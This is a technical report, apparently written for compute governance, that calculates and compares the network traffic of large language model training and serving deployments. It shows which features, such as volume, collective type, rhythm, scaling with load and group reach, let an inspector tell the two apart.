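| Plain all-reduce, even overlap | 8.6 GB | Spread over up to 1.4 seconds |
| ZeRO-1 or ZeRO-2 | 8.6 GB | Two halves, with the weight update between them |
| ZeRO-3 or FSDP | 12.9 GB | Throughout the step |
| 16 million tokens per step | 8.6 GB | One burst every 8.2 seconds |
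| 32-bit gradients | 17.2 GB | One 0.34-second burst |
| 8-bit gradients | 4.3 GB | One 0.09-second burst |

All the figures in the table are calculations. The ZeRO-3 row assumes that the chips gather the weights once per pass. If they discard the weights after each of eight micro-batches and gather them again for the next, the gathers alone come to 69 gigabytes.

### Checkpoints and failures

Training also stops and starts. The chips may pause their gradient exchange while they save a checkpoint, which in the example would take up about 840 gigabytes if it held a 32-bit copy of each weight and two 32-bit optimizer values. Hardware failures cause longer gaps. According to Si and colleagues, jobs on 100,000 GPUs stop and restart often, and setting up communication among 96,000 GPUs after a restart took more than four minutes with standard NCCL. Meta's own software cut this time by a factor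 of up to 11. With fewer than 1,000 GPUs, setup takes tens of seconds.

A failure need not stop the whole run. In Meta's scheme, the group with the broken machine shuts down, the others continue, and a replacement group joins later. If the example lost one replica this way, 32 chips would stop sending, while each remaining chip would send almost the same amount as before, because the factor would change only from 2 × 63/64 to 2 × 62/63. Operators can also move part of a job to another machine. Zabreyko and colleagues built a prototype that copies a worker's state across the network and resumes training, with about nine seconds of overhead on a testbed of five servers with one A100 each. An observer tracking the job therefore has to expect gaps in its traffic and changes of address.

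### Why the same message sizes keep returning

A gradient has the same shape as its weights, regardless of the input text. Most language models are also stacks of layers with identical dimensions. In the example, each chip's share of one layer has about 109 million weights, so its gradients take up about 219 megabytes, and a chip with 20 layers produces that amount 20 times per step. The software divides the gradients into buckets and shards of other sizes, but it divides them the same way at every step.

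In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) traced a training step of Llama 8B with 16 replicas on 16 GPUs. They gave each collective a signature consisting of its type, algorithm, protocol, data size, number of chips, number of parallel channels, slice size, and ring or tree layout. Each GPU took part in 202 collectives, but only 15 signatures appeared. Twelve were ring operations of different sizes, and the other three were reductions of single numbers. They modelled the step as taking about 0.84 seconds, so each GPU would repeat its 202 collectives about that often.

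Much larger runs show the same repetition. *NIXT* (Jia, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs that NCCL's built-in profiler recorded while Nvidia's Nemotron-4, with 340 billion weights, trained on 2,048 H100s. The run used eight-way tensor parallelism, eight pipeline stages and 32 replicas. A few combinations of group and message size made up most of the collectives. The main data-parallel exchanges ran in groups of 32 GPUs, each on a different server, with messages of 13 to 27 megabytes. Operations across all 2,048 GPUs carried only very small messages, apparently for coordination.

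Reduce-scatters made up 58.5% of the bytes and all-gathers 41.2%. All-reduces and broadcasts together made up less than 0.4%, so someone looking for one large all-reduce per step would not have found it in this run. Reduce-scatters may have carried more bytes than all-gathers because the software summed gradients in 32 bits and sent weights in 16, but this is a guess.

Groups that used only network cards carried 70.4% of the bytes, and groups that used only NVLink carried 29.6%. The NVLink share is surprisingly low compared with the 99% that Li and colleagues measured for tensor parallelism. The profiler records only a sample of collectives, which could distort the shares. Some training software, including Meta's, also moves tensor-parallel data by direct writes between chips, which a log of collectives would miss. The 70.4% figure is therefore more reliable as evidence that heavy traffic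 reaches the network than as a measure of the exact split.

Message sizes varied less than bandwidth. For the most common all-gather between servers, Jia and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the bandwidth was 17% of its mean during training, compared with 8% when the same operation ran alone. The bandwidth also took more than a minute to settle after the start. An observer matching one step with another should therefore rely more on message sizes than on durations.

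Direct comparisons of training and serving traffic are scarce. *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads*, a poster by Gupta, Li and colleagues (2025), reports that transfers were much larger in training and fine-tuning than in serving, because training exchanges weight updates and serving passes activations. They logged several models on four servers with eight H100s each, but the poster gives detailed results only for serving.

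### What an observer outside the software could recover

Bonato, Jia, Gupta and their colleagues all collected their data with software on the training machines. Flow records contain less information. They can show how much data moved, which chips exchanged it, in what order around a ring, and whether the pattern repeated, but not always which collective was used. A ring reduce-scatter and a ring all-gather of the same array send the same amounts of data to the same neighbours, so it would be hard to distinguish the 58.5% from the 41.2% in the Nemotron run using flow records alone.

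The communication library can also hide the original message sizes. Si and colleagues found that NCCL's ordinary send and receive operations cut data into pieces of 128 to 512 kilobytes, while Meta's all-reduce between groups uses 8-megabyte pieces. If a log has one entry per piece, the sizes in it mostly reflect the library's settings. To recover the original sizes, the observer has to add up the pieces between two pauses. If buckets follow each other without a pause, the observer may be able to recover only the total for the step.

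Packets alone are enough to find the bursts in a simple case. Avesani and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with about 128 million weights on seven machines with one GPU each, joined by 10-gigabit links, and used the packet recorder tcpdump to pick out the gradient exchanges. With two machines the exchange took 170 milliseconds of a 1.13-second step, and with seven it took 340 milliseconds of 1.39 seconds. The two-machine exchange was shorter than the 205 milliseconds that 256 megabytes of gradients would need on such a link, so probably either part of it overlapped with computing or the gradients were smaller than 256 megabytes. The setup had no tensor or pipeline parallelism, which would have made the exchanges harder to identify. Production traffic is messier, but Jiang and colleagues used one minute of flow records to label links in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, and all the labels were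 correct. When they left out the step that filters noise, they mistook some data-parallel links for pipeline links.

An inspector could work backwards from the traffic in the example to estimate the model's size, but would need the number format and the sharding method to narrow the estimate. Suppose flow records show 2,048 chips in 32 rings of 64, with each chip sending 8.6 gigabytes every 2.05 seconds. If each ring is performing an all-reduce, each chip holds 4.4 gigabytes of gradients, and the whole model's gradients total 140 gigabytes. The model then has 70 billion weights if the gradients are 16-bit, 35 billion if they are 32-bit, or 140 billion if they are 8-bit. If the operator uses ZeRO-3 with 16-bit numbers, the same traffic implies about 47 billion weights.

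The amount of computing doesn't depend on that choice. Estimating it requires only the number of chips in the job, a plausible speed per chip and the time the pattern has lasted. At 400 teraflop/s per chip, these 2,048 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 141 days, whichever model they were training.

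## Calculating the traffic of a serving deployment

A training run exchanges about the same number of bytes at every step because its developer sets the batch size in advance. In serving, the batch depends on how many users are waiting for answers and how long their prompts are. Most messages grow in proportion to the number of tokens in the batch, so an inspector who wants to predict serving traffic needs to know the load as well as the model and its layout.

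### Tensor parallelism

Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference*, give a formula for tensor-parallel serving. A model with L layers performs 2L + 1 all-reduces in each forward pass: the usual two per layer, plus one for the embedding step, which turns the input tokens into lists of numbers. The array in each all-reduce takes up:

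tokens in the pass × hidden size × bytes per value

The hidden size is the number of values the model passes from layer to layer for each token. At the end of the pass, the chips also gather their scores for the possible next tokens.

Xu and colleagues at Ohio State University checked the formula on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096. With a 128-token prompt and 16-bit values, the formula predicts 65 all-reduces of 128 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 1 MB, in prefill. In decode, which processes one token per pass, it predicts 65 all-reduces of about 8 KB per pass. The profiler recorded exactly those sizes, with 65 all-reduces in prefill and 8,255 in decode. The decode count is 127 times as high because prefill produces the first token of the 128-token answer and each of the other 127 needs its own decode pass.

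In Xu and colleagues' numbers for this case, prefill sends 65 messages of 1 MB and decode sends 8,255 messages of 8 KB, or about 68 MB each. Decode therefore sends far more messages but not more bytes, although they conclude that it dominates the volume of communication. The split in bytes depends only on the lengths of the prompt and the answer.

They profiled one request at a time, so the match does not cover batching. They also switched off vLLM's own all-reduce routine and used NCCL instead. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference*, extend the size formula to batches by multiplying it by the number of requests. They tested batches of 1 to 128 on eight A100 GPUs, but mainly measured times and bandwidth.

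Suppose an operator serves the 70-billion-weight model from the training example on a single server with eight GPUs. The model has 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192. The server generates 64 answers at once, and each pass takes 30 milliseconds.

1. Each all-reduce covers 64 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 1.05 MB.
2. In a ring, each chip sends 2 × 7/8 × 1.05, or about 1.84 MB, per all-reduce.
3. A pass has 161 all-reduces, so each chip sends about 295 MB.
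4. At 30 milliseconds per pass, that is about 9.8 GB per second.

All of this traffic stays inside the server.

The ring formula can also understate the volume, because rings are slow for small messages and serving software often sends data directly instead. *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026) describes the communication library for Meta's MTIA 300 chip, including experimental serving versions of all-reduce and all-to-all in which every chip writes to every other. Both finish in under 6 microseconds. If each chip in the 70-billion-parameter example sent its whole array to the other seven, it would send four times as much as in a ring, or 39 GB per second.

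Bland and colleagues say that serving jobs often use fewer servers and smaller messages than training, which makes delay more important than bandwidth. They publish message-size distributions only for training recommendation models, so their data don't measure this difference.

### How long the all-reduces last

Mirzaei and Mitra estimate the communication time for each layer as:

k × (t − 1) × (α + M ÷ (t × β))

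M is the size of the array, t the number of chips, β the bandwidth of the links, α the fixed delay of starting and synchronising a transfer, and k the number of collectives per layer. Two ring all-reduces per layer give k = 4, because each counts as a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. With large batches, the time an all-reduce takes grows almost in proportion to M. The fixed delay dominates when batches are small, and doubling the batch then barely changes the time, so an observer would do badly at inferring message sizes from durations on a lightly loaded server.

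Even at large batches, their A100s reached only about 150 GB per second in decode and 250 in prefill, on links rated at 600 GB per second in both directions combined. Communication took 30% to 40% of decode time when they split the model over many chips. If that share held in the 70-billion-parameter example, the links would be busy for 9 to 12 milliseconds of every 30, in 161 bursts of roughly 56 to 75 microseconds each.

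### Tensor parallelism across servers

Operators have good reason to keep tensor parallelism inside one server. When Xu and colleagues split a 3-billion-weight model over eight GPUs in two servers instead of four GPUs in one, the time per token rose from about 0.86 to 11.56 milliseconds. But some models don't fit in one server, and tensor parallelism across servers can still be the fastest way to decode with them.

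Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference*, ran Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights on up to 128 GPUs, four to a server. Their decode all-reduces ranged from 128 KB to 1 MB, and they wrote a faster all-reduce for messages of this size, which cut batch time by a factor of up to 1.72. It starts with a reduce-scatter inside each server. The servers then exchange their slices in pairs, with a new partner each round, and an all-gather inside each server completes the operation. Eight servers need three rounds, so in flow records each GPU would appear to exchange data with three partners in other servers instead of two neighbours in a ring.

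Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model ran this way on eight servers of four GPUs each, with the same batch and time per pass. Each GPU would hold a quarter of the array and send that quarter three times, or 0.79 MB per all-reduce. Over 161 all-reduces, it would send 127 MB per pass, or 4.2 GB per second through the network cards. This is the same average rate as the gradient exchange in the training example.

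### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism puts more serving traffic on the network between servers. *InferenceXv2*, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis, focuses on serving with large expert-parallel groups and separate chips for prefill and decode, because the firm believes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others serve models this way in production.

DeepSeek has published the most about how it serves its models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) explains that the software sends each token to its experts at one byte per value and returns the results at two bytes per value. In each expert layer, a router picks eight experts per token, and every token also passes through one shared expert. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a paper on configuring serving systems, reports that in this family of models 58 of the 61 layers are expert layers, with 256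 experts in each. The hidden size is 7,168. Suppose each chip handles 128 tokens per pass and a pass takes 50 milliseconds.

1. One token sent to one expert and back takes 7,168 × 3 bytes, or 21.5 KB.
2. With eight experts in each of 58 layers, each token produces about 10 MB.
3. With 128 tokens, each chip sends about 1.28 GB per pass.
4. At 50 milliseconds per pass, that is about 25 GB per second, or half the capacity of a 400-gigabit link.

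Step 3 assumes an even load, so that each chip returns as many results to others as it receives for its own tokens. Zhao and colleagues do a similar calculation for an idealised system with 32 tokens per chip, but they count the shared expert as a ninth transfer and include all 61 layers. Using their counts would raise the example's traffic to 30 GB per second. Eight transfers is the better number for DeepSeek's own service, where each chip has a copy of the shared expert, according to Analytics Vidhya's summary of the company's account, *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025).

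The example corresponds to 2,560 tokens per second per chip, which is realistic. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second for each eight-GPU server in a deployment of 96 H100s, or about 2,800 per chip. vLLM reports 2,200 per H200. At 10 MB per token, the traffic calculated from these measured speeds is 28 and 22 GB per second per chip.

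These figures are upper bounds because some tokens go to experts on their own chip or in their own server, and because the software can combine transfers. DeepSeek-V3's router limits each token to experts in at most four servers, so during training the software sends one copy to each server and distributes it there over NVLink. The LMSYS prefill speed shows that the bound can be well above the real traffic. At 52,300 input tokens per second per server, 10 MB per token would require 65 GB per second per chip, more than a 400-gigabit card can send.

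Newer models send less data per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that use the same three bytes per value but route each token to six experts instead of eight. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 expert layers and the same hidden size as V3, which gives 7.9 MB per token. The smaller V4-Flash has 43 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, which gives 3.2 MB.

### Which expert traffic reaches the outer network

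The group's size and the hardware determine how much of this traffic leaves the server or rack. In the deployment that Analytics Vidhya describes, a prefill unit had 32 chips in four servers and a decode unit had 144 chips in 18 servers. If tokens were spread evenly over the experts, about 75% of the expert traffic in prefill and 94% in decode went between servers. Zhao and colleagues add that DeepSeek's online service sends all its expert traffic through the network cards, which leaves the GPUs' processors free for computing. Counters on those cards would therefore also include transfers between chips in the same server.

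The 2026 deployments on 72-GPU racks can keep all of this traffic on NVLink. *ISER-MoE* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with prefill groups of 8 GPUs and decode groups of 16 or 32, and the whole service used 40 to 56 GPUs in a single rack. *FastAFD* (2026) tested decode groups of 4 to 64 GPUs, also within one rack. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) gives the settings for running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on eight chips with both tensor and expert parallelism. The same kind of service could therefore send 25 GB per second per chip over the network between servers, or almost nothing except requests and answers.

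*FastAFD* also tests a layout that puts the attention part of each layer and the experts on separate chips, with up to 17 attention servers for each expert server. Traffic flows between the two sets of chips, and each expert chip carries up to 17 times as much as each attention chip. An inspector looking for an even exchange among all members of a group would not find it in this layout.

### Lockstep, padding and overlap

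A chip can't finish an all-to-all until it has received data from every other chip in the group, so the whole group waits for the slowest chip. This happens twice in every expert layer, or 116 times per pass in the DeepSeek-V3 example. Even idle chips have to take part, so the traffic of a group of 144 chips serving unrelated users is synchronized across 18 servers, unlike the traffic of independent replicas.

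That rhythm is fast. *GC-MoE* (2026) ran V4.1-Flash on eight B300 GPUs with one token per chip, and a single expert layer took about 59 microseconds. The median times for the eight chips differed by less than 0.2 microseconds. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, which has many more tokens and includes time for attention, each expert layer would account for about 860 microseconds of the pass.

Message sizes can vary less than the router's choices would suggest. Serving software often records a sequence of GPU operations as a CUDA graph, which it can replay without scheduling every operation again. The message sizes of a standard all-to-all in such a graph must be set when the graph is recorded, before the router has picked any experts. Si and colleagues explain that the sizes must therefore allow for the worst case, in which all the tokens go to the same expert, and that padding fills the unused space.

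With padding, a chip with 128 tokens in a group of 144 chips would have to send 128 tokens' worth of data to each of the other 143, about 18 times as much as it needs to. No 400-gigabit card could do that 58 times in 50 milliseconds, so large groups need another method. Meta's version reads the actual sizes from the GPU just before the transfer. Padded messages are the same size in every pass, while the sizes of unpadded messages vary with the text.

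Si and colleagues say a typical all-to-all in serving is a few megabytes. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, each chip sends 7.3 MB to the experts and 14.7 MB back in each layer. With 32 tokens per chip, both amounts are a quarter as large.

The two exchanges in a layer may not appear as separate bursts either. DeepSeek-V3's serving software alternates between two half-batches, so that the chips exchange data for one while computing the other. V4's software divides the experts into small waves, and while the chips compute one wave, they receive tokens for the next and return results from the last. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that communication takes less time than computation in each layer, so almost all of it can happen during computation. This traffic would look nearly continuous on a byte counter.

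### Pipeline transfers

Pipeline parallelism sends far less data. Xu and colleagues found that vLLM sends two arrays the length of the hidden size for each token at every boundary between stages. For the 70-billion-parameter model with a batch of 64, that is 2.1 MB per pass, or 70 MB per second at 30 milliseconds per pass. If each stage also uses eight-way tensor parallelism, each chip sends an eighth of this, and the chips in the next stage reassemble the arrays with an all-gather.

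The two arrays are probably the output of the last layer and a running total from earlier layers, which the software sends separately. Xu and colleagues attribute them to keys and values, but that seems unlikely because each stage keeps the keys and values for its own layers, and in this model they are narrower than the measured arrays.

### Key-value caches

When different chips handle prefill and decode, the prefill chips have to send each prompt's key-value cache to the decode chips. The transfer size is the prompt length in tokens times the cache size per token, which varies widely between models. Zhao and colleagues give 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B, 328 KB for Qwen 2.5 72B, and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which stores keys and values in compressed form.

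The 70-billion-parameter model's cache is the same size per token as Qwen's, so a 2,000-token prompt produces a transfer of about 655 MB. If answers average 500 tokens and each token takes 30 milliseconds, a request occupies a place in the batch for 15 seconds. With all 64 places filled, the decode server takes about 4.3 new requests per second and receives 2.8 GB per second. These transfers go only from prefill to decode, and their timing depends on when requests arrive rather than on a fixed cycle. For DeepSeek-V3, the LMSYS prefill speed implies that each prefill server sends 3.7 GB per second.

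Recent models could make these transfers hard to notice. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduces the part of the cache that grows with the prompt to 890 bytes per token, 79 times less than in V3. A 2,000-token prompt requires transferring 1.8 MB, plus a limited amount of data about the most recent tokens. A million-token prompt requires less than 1 GB.

Caches also move to and from storage. DeepSeek keeps the main cache for at least 72 hours so that it doesn't have to process a returning user's prompt again, and puts short-lived data in a pool of memory spread over its servers. Reuse can be very high when AI agents resend a growing history with each request. In the *ISER-MoE* tests, which replayed requests from coding agents, about 95% of the cache came from earlier requests.

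An operator can keep caches off the network by storing them in the same server's main memory, as the eight-chip deployment does with a 550 GB allowance. Zhao and colleagues warn that loading caches from there can use tens of gigabytes per second on the server's internal bus. If the network card shares that bus, the loading slows expert traffic. An observer might see the all-to-alls take longer but not see the cache loading that causes it.

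### Expert rebalancing and model loading

Serving usually leaves the weights in place but sometimes moves them. Some experts receive more tokens than others, and because the chips run in lockstep, one overloaded chip delays the whole group. Operators therefore make extra copies of the busiest experts. DeepSeek's prefill units held 32 such copies per layer in addition to the 256 original experts, for a total of nine experts per chip.

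The copies have to change as demand changes. An expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 weights, or about 66 million weights, which take up 33 MB at four bits each. *ISER-MoE* gives each chip three spare places for copies. Filling all of them in all 61 layers would send each chip about 6 GB of weights, almost five times what a chip sends in one pass of the DeepSeek-V3 example. The system avoids some of this traffic because it moves nothing when every chip in the group already has the right copy. These transfers can therefore be as large as a gradient exchange, but they copy weights to the chips that need them without combining any data.

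Loading a model is a larger and rarer event. The 70-billion model takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight. Zhao and colleagues describe servers with one 400-gigabit card for storage, and such a card would need at least 2.8 seconds to deliver it. A fleet that starts ten replicas at once would read 1.4 TB. If the operator copies weights from a running replica instead of from storage, the transfer may cross the compute network. It would be a single one-way burst, with no matching traffic in the other direction. (Reinforcement learning repeats such transfers, which a later section covers.)

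### How the load changes the messages

The number of all-reduces in a pass depends only on the model, while their size follows the load. For the 70-billion model on eight chips, the formula gives:

| Tokens in the pass | What it could be | Size of each all-reduce | Sent per chip per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One answer in progress | 16 KB | 4.6 MB |
| 8 | Eight answers | 131 KB | 37 MB |
| 64 | 64 answers | 1.05 MB | 295 MB |
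| 256 | 64 answers with three draft tokens each | 4.2 MB | 1.2 GB |
| 2,000 | One prompt in prefill | 33 MB | 9.2 GB |

The traffic per second changes less with the number of users than the traffic per pass does. Even with one user, each chip has to read its 17.5 GB of weights from memory for every token, which takes an H100 at least 5 milliseconds. The average rate would then be at most about 0.9 GB per second, compared with 9.8 GB per second for 64 users, so 64 times as many users produce only about 11 times the traffic per second.

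The draft tokens in the table come from speculative decoding, in which a small, fast component predicts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. *ISER-MoE* used three draft tokens, so each request put four tokens into a pass. Rejected drafts add traffic but no output. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, with one draft token per pass, accepts 80% to 90% of drafts and generates tokens 1.8 times as fast. Two tokens' worth of traffic therefore yields about 1.8 tokens of output.

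Real loads vary widely. The busiest *ISER-MoE* configuration had 2,626 requests in progress and 16 decode chips, or at most 164 requests per chip. The least busy had 388 requests and 32 decode chips, or about 12 per chip. With four tokens per request, each chip would handle about 50 to 650 tokens per pass, a range that includes the 128 in the DeepSeek-V3 example. Both configurations ran the same model on the same type of rack, but their expert traffic per pass could differ by a factor of about 13.

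Requests usually join and leave the batch between passes, so message sizes can also change from one pass to the next. If the same chips handle both phases, a 2,000-token prompt can increase each all-reduce in the 70-billion-parameter example from 1 MB to 34 MB for one pass. Software that processes long prompts in pieces replaces this increase with several smaller ones.

CUDA graphs limit how much message sizes vary, because each recorded graph works for only one batch size. The eight-chip V4.1-Flash deployment records graphs for batches of up to 64. If the software has graphs only for certain sizes, such as 32 and 64, it has to pad a batch of 40 up to 64, and each all-reduce stays at 1.05 MB until the batch shrinks to 32. Message sizes would then move between a few fixed levels as users come and go.

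## Which features separate the two, and which do not

A training run and a serving deployment can send the same number of bytes per second through the same network card. In the worked examples, a chip training the 70-billion-weight model averages 4.2 gigabytes per second of gradients, and a chip serving that model across eight servers of four GPUs averages the same rate. An inspector has to tell them apart by which chips the traffic connects, how it responds to load, how it repeats and which way it flows. Most of the evidence on these features comes from how the software works, and the direct comparisons come from clusters of two and four servers.

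### Average volume

Traffic volume does not reliably separate training from serving. A training run moves a full set of gradients at every step, while serving moves only the intermediate results for a batch of tokens, but serving repeats its exchange many times per second. The DeepSeek-V3 serving example, with expert parallelism, sends about 25 gigabytes per second per chip, six times as much as the gradient exchange. The training example with 16 million tokens per step averages 1 gigabyte per second. An alarm set at 3 gigabytes per second would flag the serving deployment and miss that training run.

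Traffic volume separates training from serving much better when it is measured at a boundary that no serving deployment crosses. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, calculated both kinds of traffic for groups of 128 H100s that each hold one replica of Llama 3.1 405B. In training, a group would send about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. In serving, it would receive about 40,000 prompt tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less. They therefore consider bandwidth between servers a promising way to classify workloads, and think inspectors could have the method ready in under a year. Their main reservation is that low-communication training, which a later section covers, could close much of the gap.

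Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured a gap of this kind on two servers with two A100s each. Sharded training of two small models averaged 1 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, depending on the run and the averaging period. Text serving averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, at least 100,000 times less. Among the serving jobs, image generation came closest to training, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. The text model fitted inside one server, so the experiment confirms that independent replicas exchange little traffic but doesn't test a deployment that spans both servers.

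Two common serving arrangements would shrink or reverse the gap that Scher and Thiergart calculated:

- **Separate prefill and decode.** If the 128 chips only read prompts and send the key-value caches elsewhere for decoding, they send 516 kilobytes per token. At 40,000 tokens per second, that is about 21 gigabytes per second, only six times less than the gradients.
- **An expert-parallel group wider than the boundary.** Suppose 128 chips belong to a group of 320 that serves DeepSeek-V3 at the rate in the example. About 60% of their traffic goes to the other 192 chips, which comes to 1.9 terabytes per second, or 15 times the gradient traffic.

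In November 2024, before DeepSeek described serving on this scale, Scher and Thiergart assumed that about 128 chips would be enough for efficient serving. Their argument still holds if the boundary encloses the whole deployment, including prefill and decode. An inspector therefore needs to know where a deployment ends to interpret a measurement of volume.

### Which collectives appear

All-reduces and all-to-alls don't distinguish training from serving, because both workloads use them. Gupta and colleagues logged more than 600,000 all-reduces and about 3,000 all-gathers while DeepSeek-V3 answered eight queries on 16 GPUs. All-reduces also dominated their training and fine-tuning jobs, which added only broadcasts.

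A sustained mix of reduce-scatters and all-gathers is better evidence of training. Fully sharded training requires these operations, and they carried more than 99% of the bytes in the Nemotron-4 run. Ordinary tensor-parallel serving uses all-reduces instead, plus a single gather at the end of each pass.

But some serving systems produce the same mix of all-gathers and reduce-scatters. In one of vLLM's methods for expert parallelism, an all-gather sends every chip's tokens to all the others. Each chip runs its own experts on the tokens that need them, and a reduce-scatter adds up the results and returns them. vLLM uses this method by default except on certain newer NVLink systems, although it recommends other software for deployments on several servers. AMD lists the same two operations for one mode of its serving software. An inspector who finds this mix inside a server of eight H100s may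 be seeing a mixture-of-experts model served with vLLM's default settings.

The message sizes can match too. If eight chips with 128 tokens each serve DeepSeek-V3 this way, each all-gather produces an array of 14.7 megabytes. The main data-parallel messages in the Nemotron-4 run were 13 to 27 megabytes.

The mix becomes more telling as the group grows, because with this method each chip has to receive every other chip's tokens. With 64 chips, each one would send about 13 gigabytes per pass, while a 400-gigabit card can send only 2.5 gigabytes in a 50-millisecond pass. A sustained mix across dozens of servers is therefore unlikely to be this kind of decode. (This is a calculation, and it assumes 128 tokens per chip.)

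The order of operations also differs. This kind of serving alternates one all-gather with one reduce-scatter in every expert layer. Fully sharded training uses only all-gathers in the forward pass and both operations in the backward pass. The communication library's log shows this difference clearly, but the operator controls that log. In flow records, the ring versions of the two operations look the same. For training, the observer would see one transfer per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as long, so the transfers would arrive at a nearly constant pace.

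### Rhythm

Decode is as periodic as training, so the length of the cycle is more useful than the presence of one. A decode pass typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, while training steps take from about a second to 40 seconds in the runs described earlier. Training also has shorter cycles within each step, so the cycle to measure is the one that ends in a gradient exchange. For instance, if the 2.05-second example uses eight micro-batches, its pipeline traffic repeats about every quarter of a second.

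Serving can have slow cycles too. vLLM has an optional load balancer that moves experts between chips, by default every 3,000 passes, or every two and a half minutes at 50 milliseconds per pass. For DeepSeek-V3, moving one expert per layer to a chip transfers about 2.4 gigabytes. If a chip replaced all nine of its experts in every layer, it would receive about 22 gigabytes each time. These regular, widely spaced bursts of model weights would resemble some training traffic, but they would average only about 0.14 gigabytes per second over the cycle.

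Training cycles should also be steadier than serving cycles. The developer fixes the number of tokens per step, and Jiang and colleagues describe training on their production platform as clearly periodic because its steps repeat and its workload stays stable. In serving, decode passes slow down as more users join the batch and as answers get longer. Heim and colleagues likewise expect chip utilization to be roughly constant in training and variable in serving. However, a service that always runs full batches can be very steady, and checkpoints and failures interrupt training.

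Whether traffic between chips follows user demand is better evidence than either the length or the steadiness of the cycle. Most services have busy and quiet hours. In the single-server example, traffic falls from 295 to 37 megabytes per chip per pass when the server goes from 64 simultaneous answers to eight. Training traffic does not change with user demand. An inspector can check this without fast sampling by comparing traffic between chips with traffic on the data centre's outside links over a day or more.

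Internal traffic that rises and falls with requests is good evidence of serving. Traffic that doesn't follow requests is weaker evidence of training, because a model working through a long queue of documents overnight could produce the same pattern. An operator could also slow a training run at night to imitate user demand, but this wastes chip capacity. If the run averaged 60% of its peak speed, it would take about two-thirds longer.

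Scher and Thiergart suggest watching for sudden changes across many chips, such as when a run starts or pauses to save a checkpoint. They cite the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which caused power swings of tens of megawatts. They also think an operator could hide such changes with little overhead, for example by adding servers to the job gradually. Serving can cause sudden changes too. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin's serving job loaded its model, they recorded a burst that exceeded the threshold they had set to detect training.

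### What the bytes scale with

The size of a gradient exchange depends on the number of weights, while the size of most serving messages depends on the number of tokens being processed. If a developer doubles the tokens in each training step, the gradient burst stays the same size and comes about half as often. If a service doubles the number of answers in a decode batch, its messages double in size, but the time between passes less than doubles.

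The evidence on serving is good but narrow, because the tests by Xu and colleagues covered only one request at a time. In those tests, message sizes followed the number of tokens exactly, and splitting the model over more chips changed neither the number nor the size of the all-reduces. The evidence on training comes from the formula for gradient traffic and from logs such as Nemotron-4's, in which the same message sizes recur.

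Changes in collective size are a much more reliable guide than any single size. *NUNA* (Green, Won and colleagues, 2026) compares the collectives of several models in training and serving. In serving on 64 GPUs, decode collectives were typically kilobytes in size, and prefill collectives reached tens of megabytes. In public traces of real training jobs on 2 to 256 GPUs, most collectives were 100 megabytes or smaller, and in several traces most were under 10 megabytes. A 10-megabyte collective could therefore come from either workload. A steady stream of 100-megabyte collectives suggests training, but *NUNA* found these mainly in the larger dense language models.

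An inspector also has to look at the exchange between replicas, because it is the only training transfer with a fixed size that depends on the number of weights. Training also sends activations for tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, and their sizes depend on the number of tokens, as they do in serving. Serving can produce fixed sizes too, if the software pads its messages or the load never changes, and it moves data in proportion to the number of weights when it loads a model or rebalances experts.

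Another check is whether the traffic on the outside links is consistent with serving, given the internal traffic. At 10 megabytes of expert traffic per token, a 320-chip DeepSeek-V3 deployment sending 25 gigabytes per second per chip would process about 800,000 tokens per second. Sending all of them to users would take about 1.6 gigabits per second on the outside links, at the 250 bytes per token used earlier. If the outside links carry a hundredth of that, either the chips are not serving or most of the output stays in the building. Output can stay inside for innocent reasons. Many services generate long chains of reasoning that users never see, and AI agents may pass text to each other within the data centre.

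### How far the exchange reaches

Training has to connect all its replicas. In the 2,048-chip example, the gradient rings and the groups that split each replica link every chip to every other, directly or through other chips. If an operator used the same chips to serve the model from eight-chip servers, they would form 256 separate groups. Jiang and colleagues used these connections to find jobs on their platform, because GPUs exchange data only with others in the same job and keep the same partners throughout the run.

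Very wide expert-parallel groups weaken this difference. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) states that one decoding deployment of DeepSeek-V3 uses 320 GPUs. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system for DeepSeek-R1 that gives each of the model's 256 routed experts its own processor, so every expert layer involves hundreds of chips. Operators spread the experts out so that each can process tokens from many users at once. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) explains that every chip may then send tokens to every other.

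So 320 chips answering unrelated users form a single connected group, as 320 chips training one model would. An inspector can no longer distinguish the two by group size, except for the largest training runs, which need more than 100 times as many chips. Serving deployments may also get smaller. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* argues for separating attention from the experts partly because this works with fewer chips, and several of the 2026 deployments described earlier fit inside one rack.

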